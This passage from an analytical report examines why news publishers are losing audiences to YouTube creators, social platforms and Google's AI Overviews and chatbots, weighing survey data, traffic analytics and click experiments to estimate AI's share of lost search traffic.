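Creators' companies have also begun to recruit from broadcasters. In *Znani dziennikarze Polsatu w Kanale Zero. Są wyniki*, Puzyr (2026) reported in October that Przemysław Talkowski and Michał Bebło, well-known journalists from the Polish television company Polsat, had started shows on the YouTube channel Kanał Zero. Kanał Zero is a creator's business that competes with Polsat and increasingly operates like a television station.

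The departures hurt publishers most if audiences stay loyal to the people who leave, and some evidence suggests they don't always. The Daily Wire, an American company built around the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, gained few or no YouTube subscribers in 15 of the 16 months to spring 2026. Views of Shapiro's own videos had fallen by nearly 70% since December 2024, and the company had cut 13% of its staff since the start of 2026, according to Post reporting that The New Republic summarises. An audience that comes for one person can tire of that person, while a newspaper has other writers to offer.

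### Politicians who no longer need the interview

Politicians used to put up with reporters' questions partly because newspapers and broadcasters had the audience. Creators can now offer an audience too, and some ask easier questions. Before the 2024 American election, Donald Trump courted Joe Rogan and the Nelk Boys, a group of YouTubers, while Kamala Harris went on *Call Her Daddy*, a podcast about relationships and mental health with many young female listeners. The governments of France, Australia, Mexico and Britain have also included creators in their media plans.

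Andrzej Duda went a step further and became a presenter himself. In September 2025, a month after his ten years as president of Poland ended, he announced a programme on the YouTube channel Kanał Zero. The channel's founder, the former sports journalist Krzysztof Stanowski, said it would run to 16 episodes, according to Notes from Poland's *Former Polish president Duda launches YouTube show* (2025). Duda was to discuss his presidency with people from that time, comment on current issues and promote his new book. His former colleagues had less reason than a reporter to press him on his most disputed decisions. Adam Szynol, a journalism professor at the University of Wrocław, objected to the show as "a certain devaluation of the dignity" of former presidents.

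The following month Duda joined the financial technology firm ZEN.COM to help it deal with regulators. ZEN.COM is a commercial partner of Kanał Zero, according to Notes from Poland's *Former Polish president Duda joins fintech firm* (2025). A political reporter would ask about such a connection, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

Duda is an imperfect example of a politician avoiding the press because he had already left office, though he was 53, had not ruled out becoming prime minister, and had given at least one ordinary interview that same week. Kanał Zero is also more than a refuge from journalists. Its live interviews with the 2025 presidential candidates were "fiery" and the questions critical, according to Hype&Hyper's *The Polish Joe Rogan?*, and the one with the eventual winner, Karol Nawrocki, drew 2.3 million views. Stanowski was also a candidate, though openly as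 a stunt. The tough interviews may be a bigger problem for a rival broadcaster than the soft ones, because viewers have less reason to watch its own interviews if Kanał Zero has already asked the important questions.

### Why creators think audiences prefer them

Creators tend to credit their success to how they treat their audience. Jorgenson told CJR that being wrong about the news embarrasses people, so in the videos Jorgenson often plays the one who fell for a false story. "Humor makes people feel less stupid," Jorgenson said. Jorgenson also says that LNI checks its facts and publishes corrections. Jorgenson uses the words "independent journalist" in videos so that viewers can tell the work from that of people who only repackage the news.

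Independence is a large part of the appeal. Interview Magazine's *The Epstein Stuff Does Pretty Well* (2025), a set of interviews with six TikTok reporters, describes their viewers as a generation "deeply distrustful" of corporate media. Newman offers a related explanation in the Reuters Institute's *The true global impact of news creators* (2026), which is that many creators are open about their strong opinions, so their followers think they know whom they are dealing with. Newman thinks most creators don't compete directly with news media because they comment on or explain stories that reporters have already gathered. That is only partly reassuring for publishers, since a commentator who depends entirely on a newspaper's reporting can still end up with the viewers and the sponsors.

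In countries where the government controls much of the press, some creators do work that established outlets can't. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) cites an estimate that the government controls about 90% of Turkey's national media. The five creators Turkish respondents mentioned most are all critics of the government, and many others on the list are journalists who can no longer work freely in mainstream media.

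In Hungary, Facebook and YouTube became important channels for opponents of Viktor Orbán while his government still dominated the mainstream media. Péter Juhász used them to campaign against oligarchs and the capture of the press, and the creator-led brand Jólvanezígy mixed political analysis with jokes. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in the 2026 election, had built a following with personal, unscripted posts alleging corruption. Like Duda, Magyar was a politician speaking directly to the public, but the government he was accusing influenced much of the Hungarian press he bypassed.

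Serbia fits this pattern less well. The Institute groups it with the United States, Brazil and Poland as a polarised country where the most-mentioned creators tend to be strident partisan commentators. The Institute's categories overlap, so some Serbian creators may well also be independent critics. But a Serbian viewer who gives up on a partisan television channel could easily end up watching an equally partisan YouTuber.

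## The view that both continue an older drift away from news sites

Both arguments so far assume that, without a chatbot or a YouTuber, many people would have visited a newspaper's site or watched a broadcaster's bulletin. Some people who follow news audiences closely doubt this, because they think many readers were already losing interest in news, or relying on platforms to show it to them, before ChatGPT existed. If they are right, publishers might not get most of those readers back even if they won every dispute with Google and hired popular YouTubers.

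Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who ran search strategy at *The Telegraph*, makes the argument most bluntly. In Search Engine Journal's *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, he wrote that AI "is not the root cause of our problems", which he thinks come partly from audiences. Jim Egan, a former chief executive of BBC World News, makes a broader and milder case in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Egan, who succeeded Newman as the report's lead author, describes a "drift" away from television and news sites, but he also calls AI perhaps the most consequential disruption to the industry since the iPhone.

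### The Digital News Report

Egan's evidence comes from an online survey. The polling company YouGov questioned 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each, between mid-January and the end of February 2026. It set quotas for age, gender and region, and weighted the answers to match each population. One of the main questions was which sources people had used for news in the past week.

The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* sets out the survey's limits. Online panels include too few older and poorer people, so the results tend to overstate online news use and understate television and print. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the survey is skewed towards younger English speakers, as is the mapping of news creators. The sample was not random, as in Newman's survey of executives, and the Institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as very unlikely to be significant.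 People also misremember what they did, and someone who glanced at a BBC clip on Instagram may not recall it as news. These errors matter less for trends, provided they stay about the same from year to year.

Google also helped fund the survey. The Reuters Institute's press release, *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026), names the Google News Initiative as the main sponsor and YouTube as another supporter. An explanation based on changing audiences suits Google better than one based on its search page. That is a reason to check Egan's account against traffic data, though not evidence that Google shaped it.

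### Less use and less interest

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used television news in the past week | about 65% (2020) | 52% |
| Used publishers' sites or apps for news in the past week | about 63% (2020) | 51% |
| Used only social and video platforms for news | 6% (2020) | 12% |
| Very or extremely interested in news | 59% (2021) | 46% |
| Sometimes or often avoid news | 29% (2017) | 42% |

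Publishers have known for years that television news was losing viewers. Their own sites and apps have fallen 12 points since 2020, compared with 13 for television, but that decline has received less attention. At the survey's launch, Egan said these sites were "now behaving like traditional formats", according to One Man and His Blog's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026).

In 2026, for the first time, more people used social and video platforms for news (54%) than used publishers' sites (51%) or television. The lead over television is only two points, so it may not reflect a real difference. Egan prefers "drift" to "shift" because the platforms' share had been largely stable since 2020, and they took the lead mainly because everything else fell. They gained three points in the latest year, perhaps partly because Meta, Facebook's owner, decided to show people more news.

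The fall in interest probably looks steeper because the comparison starts at the height of the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to follow the news. But news avoidance has risen since 2017, which suggests that the decline is more than a return to normal.

The Reuters Institute's *The different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news* (2026) examines how these audiences shrank. Researchers asked people who had not used a source in the past week whether they had ever used it weekly. A source's adoption rate is the share of people who are current or former users, and its retention rate is the share of that group who still use it. For television, 52% were current users and 27% were former ones, so adoption was 79% and retention was 66%. Both rates were much lower for newspapers, with adoption at 49% and retention at 27%.

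Use of publishers' sites and apps follows a pattern similar to television's. Overall, 71% of people have used them weekly at some point. Adults under 35 are as likely as older people to have done so, but their retention rate is ten percentage points lower.

The survey does not show when these people left or what they do now. Some may have replaced a news site with a YouTuber, and others may not have replaced it at all. Among people who used to watch television news weekly, 9% now use none of the news sources in the questionnaire. In the Philippines, weekly use of television news fell from 66% to 42% between 2020 and 2026, newspapers from 22% to 10%, and radio from 25% to 14%. A data scientist quoted in *Filipinos consuming less news, not switching platforms* (2026) thinks many people there are simply consuming less news.

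### Visits that don't depend on Google

Clarkson-Bennett's evidence comes from direct visits to news sites, which people make by typing an address or opening a bookmark, and from branded searches, in which they type a publisher's name into Google. Direct visits are especially useful for testing the case against AI search, because Google can't put a summary in front of someone who goes straight to a newspaper's site.

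His figures, estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, cover 15 publishers over three years. Direct traffic fell 33.1% at popular titles, 23.4% at premium ones and 19.9% in the public service group. It fell about a third faster among people under 35 than among older readers. Branded searches fell 25% to 56% for the titles with enough data to measure, and those for the *Daily Mail* had been declining since a peak in 2013.

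The 2013 peak is the only one of these figures that clearly predates AI. The three-year period began after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show that the decline in direct traffic is older than chatbots. Someone who now asks ChatGPT for the day's news no longer types a newspaper's address or searches for its name. Falling direct traffic therefore suggests that AI Overviews aren't the whole explanation, but AI in general still could be.

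A fall in direct traffic may also reflect a move to apps. YouTube lost 17.8% of its direct traffic over the same period, but Clarkson-Bennett acknowledges that people may only have moved to its app, and that one could say the same of publishers. He also treats direct visits and branded searches as independent measures of a fading habit, but a reader who installs a newspaper's app may stop doing both. But apps can't explain the whole decline, because the Reuters Institute found a 12-point fall with a question that covered apps as well as websites.

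Chartbeat's figures are harder to reconcile with his argument. Its *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) reports that direct traffic stayed stable for two years across thousands of news and media sites, and calls search "the one channel that's actually broken". Total page views fell only about 6% between 2024 and 2025, and 2024 was an unusually busy year for elections.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of sites. Many of the titles Clarkson-Bennett names are British, and the two with the largest falls in direct traffic, the *Birmingham Mail* (54.6%) and the *Mirror* (52.9%), both belong to Reach. *The Telegraph* lost only 8.9%. Chartbeat also counts page views rather than people, so a smaller group of loyal readers who open more articles can keep its totals steady. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to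 about 41% since November 2025, which would fit Egan's finding that fewer keen news readers remain but they are about as engaged as before. Direct traffic has probably collapsed at some popular British titles, but the evidence for a collapse across the industry is weak.

### The traffic from Facebook and X

Publishers lost much of their traffic from social networks before their search traffic fell. Referrals from Facebook fell 43% and those from X fell 46% between May 2023 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat data that Tobitt reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026). In the last year of that period, referrals rose 9% from Facebook and 15% from X, which implies that referrals from each had roughly halved by November 2024.

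Referrals from Facebook fell because the company gave news lower priority in its feed and favoured videos. In January 2025 it began showing more news and politics again, and referrals recovered a little. Referrals from X more likely fell because fewer of its news users were seeing or clicking links than because its audience shrank. The share of people who use X for news has changed little since 2014 in the 12 markets that the Reuters Institute has followed longest. Both companies sell advertising in their feeds, so they have a reason to keep people there. Publishers may have added to the decline by putting less effort into the two networks, as most of Newman's respondents planned to do.

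None of this required a chatbot. But Facebook's preference for video probably did help creators, who were making a lot of it.

Clarkson-Bennett and Jessie Willms, who handles search strategy for *The Guardian* in the United States, think search hid these problems for a while. Sitebulb's *Is AI Killing Publisher Search Traffic?* (2026), an account of their joint webinar, argues that younger readers were already leaving but visitors from Google kept the totals looking healthy. The Chartbeat figures support this. While Facebook and X referrals were halving, visits from Google search rose by almost a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024, although the American election made that November unusually busy. A publisher that looked only at its total traffic could easily have missed the drop in visits from social media.

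Clarkson-Bennett also points out that Google was answering questions on its own results page long before AI Overviews. It showed extracts from websites, boxes of facts and lists of related questions that could make a click unnecessary. He thinks AI accelerated a change that was already well under way.

### One change in distribution

A newspaper that prints and delivers its own copies decides what goes on the front page and who receives it, and it has similar control over its own website. When people get their news through Facebook, YouTube or ChatGPT, another company decides which stories they see and whether there is a link. Egan calls this "platformisation". On this view, AI answers and creators' videos result from the same change, because both reach people through services that publishers don't run.

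Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* treats generative AI as a continuation of the relationship between platforms and publishers, with ChatGPT's launch as the rough start of a new era in that relationship. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute and a co-author of the survey, stresses platforms' power over format, writing in *2026 Digital News Report out* (2026) that the growing formats are those that "platforms prioritize and users engage with".

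Video shows this drift most clearly. Some 77% of people now watch news video online each week, but the share who watch it on publishers' own sites and apps fell by five points in a year, to 23%, even though publishers had spent years trying to build that audience. Some of the viewing on platforms is of publishers' own clips, though the survey can't measure how much, so a broadcaster may have more viewers than these figures suggest while controlling fewer of the places where they watch.

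Differences between countries also support this view. On average, 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% in 2025. The share is 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but only 4% in Britain, the lowest of the 48 markets. Egan found that chatbot use for news is generally higher where people already rely on search, social networks, video platforms and news aggregators, and lower where they go directly to publishers. Use of news creators follows much the same pattern.

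This is consistent with both being part of a single change, but doesn't prove it. Countries with many young people may take up every new service faster, without one habit leading to another. The chatbot figure also leaves out Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Someone in Britain who has never opened ChatGPT can still read an AI summary in search results, so low chatbot use doesn't protect British publishers from losing search traffic.

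Treating the two as one change also obscures the fact that publishers can copy or hire creators but can't do either with Google.

### What an older decline can't explain

The decline in the use of news sites began before AI, but AI can still speed it up, and recent figures suggest that the decline has accelerated. The Reuters Institute's survey found that the share of people using publishers' sites has fallen by an average of about 3.5% a year since 2020. TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year*, which drew on Press Gazette's analysis, reported that visits fell 26% in a year for British news sites and 13% for American ones. These figures measure different things, since people can visit a site less often without giving it up, but a slow loss of interest is unlikely to explain a 26% fall in one year.

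The argument about audience habits is weakest for search. The share of people who use search as their main way to find news did not change among older people in 2026, and fell only three points among those under 35. Yet Google search traffic to publishers had fallen by a third. People were still searching for news about as much as before, so most of the loss must have come from what happened after they searched. Egan likewise warns that referrals can fall even when habits are stable.

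Creators may be one reason people go to platforms, so an older drift towards platforms doesn't show that creators are harmless. The share of people who use TikTok for any purpose rose from 15% to 37% in five years. Clarkson-Bennett says that younger people trust individuals over brands, and he advises publishers to work with creators, so his explanation has much in common with the view that creators are the problem. Nielsen is more doubtful that creators take audiences from news organisations, since people who follow creators also use more traditional media than average.

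Falling interest in news may be partly an effect of platforms. In his written overview, Egan suggests that people are leaving news sites partly because they care less about news. In the Reuters Institute's podcast, he adds that interest may have fallen because so much else on a phone competes for attention. Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally come across news while they are there for something else. If someone stops opening a news site and scrolls past the news in a feed, the software will probably show them less of it, and they may tell YouGov a year later that they aren't very interested in news.

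Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years to find out which came first, but the Digital News Report surveys a separate sample each year. Events also affect news avoidance, which rose nine points in Norway in a single year. Egan thinks heavy coverage of two scandals involving the crown princess may have put people off. A gradual move to platforms is unlikely to have caused such a sudden rise.

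## How much search traffic AI has taken

Publishers get far fewer visits from Google search than they did in late 2024, but traffic figures alone can't show how much of the loss AI caused. The number of visits depends on how many people search for news, which sites Google ranks highly and whether people click on the results. AI Overviews mainly affect whether people click.

### A fall measured from an election month

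The most quoted measurement is the 33% fall in Google search referrals that Chartbeat recorded across more than 2,500 sites in the year to November 2025. But Tobitt also reported that referrals were down only 21% since May 2023, so they must have risen before this decline.

The two percentages imply that referrals rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. If May 2023 counts as 100, referrals stood at 79 in November 2025. That was 67% of the level a year earlier, so the November 2024 level was 79 ÷ 0.67, or about 118. The same calculation gives very different results for the United States and Europe.

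| Region | Year to November 2025 | May 2023 to November 2025 | Level in November 2024 (May 2023 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | –33% | –21% | 118 |
| United States | –38% | –22% | 126 |
| Europe | –17% | –17% | 100 |

The presidential election of 5 November 2024 probably explains much of the American peak. Clicks from Google search to news publishers rose eightfold on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026). A day at eight times the normal level adds seven ordinary days' worth of clicks, or about 23% of a 30-day month. That is close to the American excess of 26% in November 2024, although a presidential election attracts more interest and the two sets of publishers may differ.

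The 38% fall in the United States therefore exaggerates the lasting loss. Measured from May 2023, the loss was 22% over two and a half years. A single month is not an ideal baseline either, but May 2023 was a year before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States.

The election doesn't explain the whole decline. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) compared December 2024, when the voting was over, with December 2025 and found that page views from Google search fell 34%. Interest in the change of president may have kept traffic higher than usual in December 2024, but the report also found that the decline was steepest after the middle of 2025, well after the election had faded from the news.

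Europe had no election peak to distort the comparison. Its referrals in November 2024 were level with those in May 2023, and the whole 17% fall came in the following year. Google began showing AI Overviews by default in the European Union in early 2025, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but other changes in Europe that year could also explain the fall.

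Timing is also the main evidence in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), which uses estimates from the analytics company Semrush. Visits to news publishers from search were broadly stable until AI Overviews arrived in May 2024, and then fell. But in August 2024 Google released a core update, a broad change to how it ranks pages, which could have reduced the same publishers' traffic. The Semrush estimates also don't match Chartbeat's data very well, in which referrals were still above their 2023 level in November 2024.

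The 21% fall in referrals from Google Discover in the year to November 2025 is another reason not to blame AI Overviews for every lost visit from Google. Discover involves no search, so an overview can't have replaced those visits. Changes to the feed, or less interest in news after an election year, seem more likely causes.

Counting Google Discover as search can also hide a loss of traffic from ordinary search results. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* used Chartbeat data on 565 American and British news publishers. "Search" provided 19% of their traffic in July 2025, little changed since early 2019, but that category included Discover, which by then was sending them more visits than Google's ordinary results.

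### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

Researchers can measure AI's effect more closely by looking at individual searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. The participants visited about 91,000 Google search pages in March 2025, and 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a search result on 8% of the pages with an overview and 15% of those without. They clicked on a source cited in the overview on only 1% of the pages that had one.

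These percentages alone can't show that overviews put people off clicking, because Google shows overviews more often for longer searches and for questions, and someone who types a question may want only a quick answer. The researchers used a regression to adjust for the length and wording of the search and for each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click were still about half as high when an overview appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches.

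Pew's regression can't adjust for what people wanted to know, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview in the meantime.

The AOP's British survey found a smaller effect. According to Reeves, an AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through to the source. But people probably overestimate how often they click. About a third told Ipsos they would click a media link on a page with an overview, whereas Pew's panel clicked a result on about one in twelve such pages. The questions weren't identical, but the gap makes the 18% a poor guide to lost visits.

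The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop. Each participant installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. Participants were randomly divided into three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for the first group and sent the third to AI Mode. For the second, it removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Hardly anyone with an ordinary results page noticed a change.

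| Searches | Clicks per search, overviews shown | Clicks per search, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw it made 38% fewer clicks to outside websites than people for whom the extension hid it. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with overviews and 54% without. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved much the same, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference. By July, when Agarwal (2026) presented the work at a seminar, the estimated reduction had risen to 39.8%.

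Sites at the top of Google's ranking lost the most. When an overview appeared above the results, the first result received 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. An overview further down the page made no measurable difference. Google doesn't place overviews at random, so the kind of search may explain part of the difference between the two positions.

The experiment also tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are higher quality. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported that people in both groups spent about the same time on the sites they visited and were about equally likely to leave quickly. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

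The participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, and the results cover visits to all kinds of websites. Overviews may do less damage to news sites, because Google doesn't show them for many breaking stories. They may do more damage on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the uneven rollout of AI Overviews as a natural experiment on Wikipedia traffic. The feature became standard for American users in May 2024 but had not reached most German and French readers by the end of that year. The researchers compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the German versions of the same articles, and made the same comparison with French.

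Average monthly search visits to the English articles fell 15.7% between the months before May 2024 and the rest of that year. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, although few of their readers had AI Overviews. The English articles therefore kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%. The ratio of the two is 94.5%, so the English articles lost about 5.5% relative to the German versions. The same calculation with the French versions gives 4.8%. A before-and-after comparison of the English articles alone would have made the effect of AI look about three times as large.

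The 5% effect on Wikipedia is not directly comparable with the randomised experiment's 38%, because it covers all search visits, including those from people who never saw an overview. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The American figure may be lower, because Google introduced overviews in other countries before the end of 2024.

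DMG Media's fall of up to 89%, which Abu-Fadel dates to 2025, is much larger than any of these. But it is the worst case the company found, and a company arguing for regulation had good reason to choose it. It is also a fall in click-through rate, which doesn't measure how many people saw the link. If one search term brings a newspaper 1% of its visits, and people search for it as often as before, an 89% fall in the click-through rate for that term reduces the newspaper's total visits by less than 1%.

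### From clicks per search to total visits

A publisher's visits from search equal the number of times its links appear multiplied by the share of appearances that lead to a click. Goodwin reports that the click rate rose about 2.4-fold, from 2.6% to 6.3%, on Election Day in 2026, when Google showed live results and Top Stories instead of AI Overviews. Since clicks rose eightfold, publishers' links must also have appeared more than three times as often, if both figures describe the same results. The missing overviews may partly explain the higher click rate, but people following a close race also have more reason to click.

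In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people searched about as often with overviews as without them, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits overall. The total loss was well below 38% because most searches produced no overview. Across all searches, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, which implies a loss of 19%. But part of that difference comes from searches that never had an overview and is probably chance. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw overviews made about 51 clicks. Hiding the overviews added seven to eight clicks on the affected searches, which implies that overviews had removed about 13% of the total.

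AI Overviews had probably reduced clicks from Google to outside websites by 13% to 19% among American desktop users by early 2026. The share of publishers' losses this explains depends on the starting month. Publishers' search referrals in the United States fell 22% between May 2023, before overviews existed, and November 2025. If overviews affected news sites about as much as other sites, they could account for more than half of that fall. Between November 2024, the month of the presidential election, and November 2025, referrals fell 38%. On the same assumption, overviews could explain at most half of that fall, and the share would be lower because Google was already showing some overviews in November 2024.

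Publishers could lose considerably more search traffic to AI Mode than they have lost to overviews if Google makes it the normal way to search. Participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many participants disliked AI Mode enough to drop out or install software to get around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

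The experiment also can't measure how many questions people asked ChatGPT instead of Google. UCLA Anderson Review describes research showing that people search the web less after they adopt chatbots. It also cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That percentage leaves out questions people took to a chatbot instead. It also doesn't isolate AI's effect, since many searches ended without a click before AI Overviews existed.

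### The decline in 2026

Much of the evidence published in 2026 describes 2025. In the AOP's traffic study, for example, visits from Google search to the eight publishing groups combined fell 7.1% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second. Reeves calculated that page views from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027 if this continued. The arithmetic is right, since ten successive falls of 7.1% leave about 48%, but a single change from winter to spring is weak evidence for a trend lasting more than two years.

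More recent data suggest a faster decline. In September 2026, Google search traffic to publishers was down 40% year on year (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). Discover's decline had steepened too. The comparison was with 2025, so the 2024 American presidential election can't have inflated the starting point.

Search's share of North American publishers' page views also fell, from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that search's share can shrink without a drop in visits from search if other traffic grows. But Rijo also reports that overall traffic held steady. If it had stayed exactly level, page views from search would have fallen by 43%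 (9/21).

Individual companies report losses of a similar size. Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, said its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). At the magazine publisher People Inc., Google search's share of traffic had dropped from 54% to 24% by November 2025 (Digiday, *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*). Neither company is a typical newspaper, and the service content many magazines publish is easier for AI to summarise.

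AI Overviews alone probably can't explain a 40% fall in one year. If Google had gone from showing them on 42% of searches to showing them on all searches, the rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that clicks per search would have dropped from 0.52 to about 0.4, or roughly a quarter. Moving everyone to AI Mode would have cut clicks by 31%. Either AI answers now hurt publishers more than they hurt the average website in the experiment, or something else is also reducing publishers' traffic. People may be taking their questions to chatbots, or Google may be ranking publishers lower.

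Small publishers have lost the most. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Sites with 10,000 to 100,000 lost 47%, and larger sites lost 22%. Chartbeat labels the same percentages "YoY" (year over year) in its own report, which would make the decline much faster.

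Chartbeat attributes the difference to brand recognition and direct relationships with readers. A familiar name may well persuade people to click, but Chartbeat sells audience-building tools and has an interest in recommending them. Small sites may also publish more of the guides and reference material that AI summarises well.

The executives in Newman's survey expected a 43% fall in search traffic over three years. If traffic is now 40% lower than a year ago, nearly all of that loss has happened in one year. For the forecast to be right, traffic could fall only another 5% in total over the next two years. Part of the 40% fall came before the executives answered in late 2025, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. But their forecast weighted small and large publishers equally, and small publishers have lost a larger share of their traffic than publishers overall. Unless the decline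 slows sharply, the forecast will prove too optimistic.

### Why links from chatbots don't fill the gap

Publishers' page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

According to Newman's forecast, Google search sends publishers about 500 visits for every one from ChatGPT. A 43% fall in search traffic would remove 215 of those 500 visits, so ChatGPT's referrals would need to grow roughly 215-fold to replace them. If they tripled every year, that would take almost five years.

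Referrals may not keep tripling. Visits to ChatGPT grew 48% in the United States over the year to late summer 2026, according to *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026). At that rate, a 215-fold rise in referrals would take nearly 14 years. Referrals could grow faster than visits if OpenAI made the links more prominent or users clicked on them more often.

The ratio has probably narrowed since Newman wrote. If ChatGPT's referrals tripled again in 2026 while Google's fell 40%, Google would now send 100 visits for every one from ChatGPT. But publishers would have gained only one visit from ChatGPT for every 100 they lost from Google.

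News sites also get fewer page views, on average, per article that chatbots link to than some other sites do. Between January 2024 and early February 2026, news and media sites averaged 4.8 page views from AI platforms per article, compared with 10.6 for home and garden sites and 8.6 for health sites, according to Chartbeat. News sites still received the most page views in total because chatbots linked to so many of their articles. A newspaper would therefore struggle to make up its lost traffic with a few stories that do well in ChatGPT.

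### The data that would settle AI's share

Google holds most of the data needed to measure how much search traffic AI has taken. The click reports it introduced in December 2026 are not enough, because they leave out the visits that AI answers prevented. Comparing searches with and without an AI overview only partly solves this, because Google chooses which searches get one and, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), does not publish its criteria. Outside researchers therefore can't be sure they are comparing similar searches.

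The new opt-out won't isolate the overview's effect on traffic either, because an overview can still draw on rivals' articles. A newspaper can measure what it gains or loses by withdrawing, but not how many visits it would get without the overview.

Google could run a better test by switching off AI Overviews for a small, randomly chosen group of users. It would need to count searches as well as clicks, and report visits to news sites separately for phones and computers. Running the test for several months would be more informative than Agarwal and Sen's two weeks, since people may click less as they get used to AI answers. Google could test AI Mode the same way. Independent researchers would need access to the results.

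Even a perfect experiment inside Google would miss people who had stopped using it for news. To count them, researchers would need to follow the same people across Google, ChatGPT and publishers' own sites and apps, starting before those people began using chatbots. Pew's panel comes closest, but its published results cover only one month.

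## Whether creators and chatbots replace news outlets or add to them

A reader who no longer clicks through to a publisher from Google may still open its app or watch its evening bulletin. The loss is more serious if that reader has started using a creator or a chatbot instead. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute predicted that personality-led news would grow "at the expense of media institutions". Its Digital News Report, published in June, mostly suggests that such news adds to traditional outlets rather than replacing them.

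### How many people use each

Across the 48 markets in that survey, 27% of people had got news in the past week from creators who focus on news, according to the Reuters Institute. The share rises to 46% when gamers, comedians and other creators who only sometimes talk about current affairs are included. Ten percent used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

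The 46% is a loose measure of competition, since it presumably includes people who heard creators on other subjects, such as gaming, mention news in passing. Even the 27% may include some people who were watching a publisher's own staff. The Reuters Institute found that many of the "creators" respondents named in Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden were journalists or presenters from traditional news organisations. One was Jan Böhmermann, a satirist with a weekly show on the German public broadcaster ZDF.

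Creators have their largest news audiences in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and their smallest in Europe and Japan. Most respondents in Kenya and Nigeria use them for news every week, though the samples there lean towards younger English speakers. Chatbot use for news ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. It doubled in a year in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

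The flat American figure is probably out of date. The Pew Research Center's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. The two surveys needn't conflict, because the Institute asked about the past week, while Pew asked six months later how often people got news this way. In Pew's survey, 65% never got news from chatbots, and only 1% preferred them to other sources. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found from the same survey that far more American adults, seven in ten, got news from search at least sometimes.

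A newer international survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), also found growth. It covered about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between mid-August and late September. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% had used AI for news in the past week, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

These figures understate how much AI competes with publishers. They leave out the AI summaries in search results, which 57% of people in the nine countries had seen in the past week. They also depend on what people call news. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to choose a mortgage may not count the answer as news, though many newspapers publish mortgage guides. The share using AI to get information of any kind was 38%, up from 11% in 2024.

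### The evidence that they add to news outlets

Nielsen points out that people who follow creators use more traditional media than average. According to the Reuters Institute, they also use individual online news brands more than average. This was true both in Nigeria and Kenya, where creator use is highest, and in Denmark and the Netherlands, where it is lowest, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one market.

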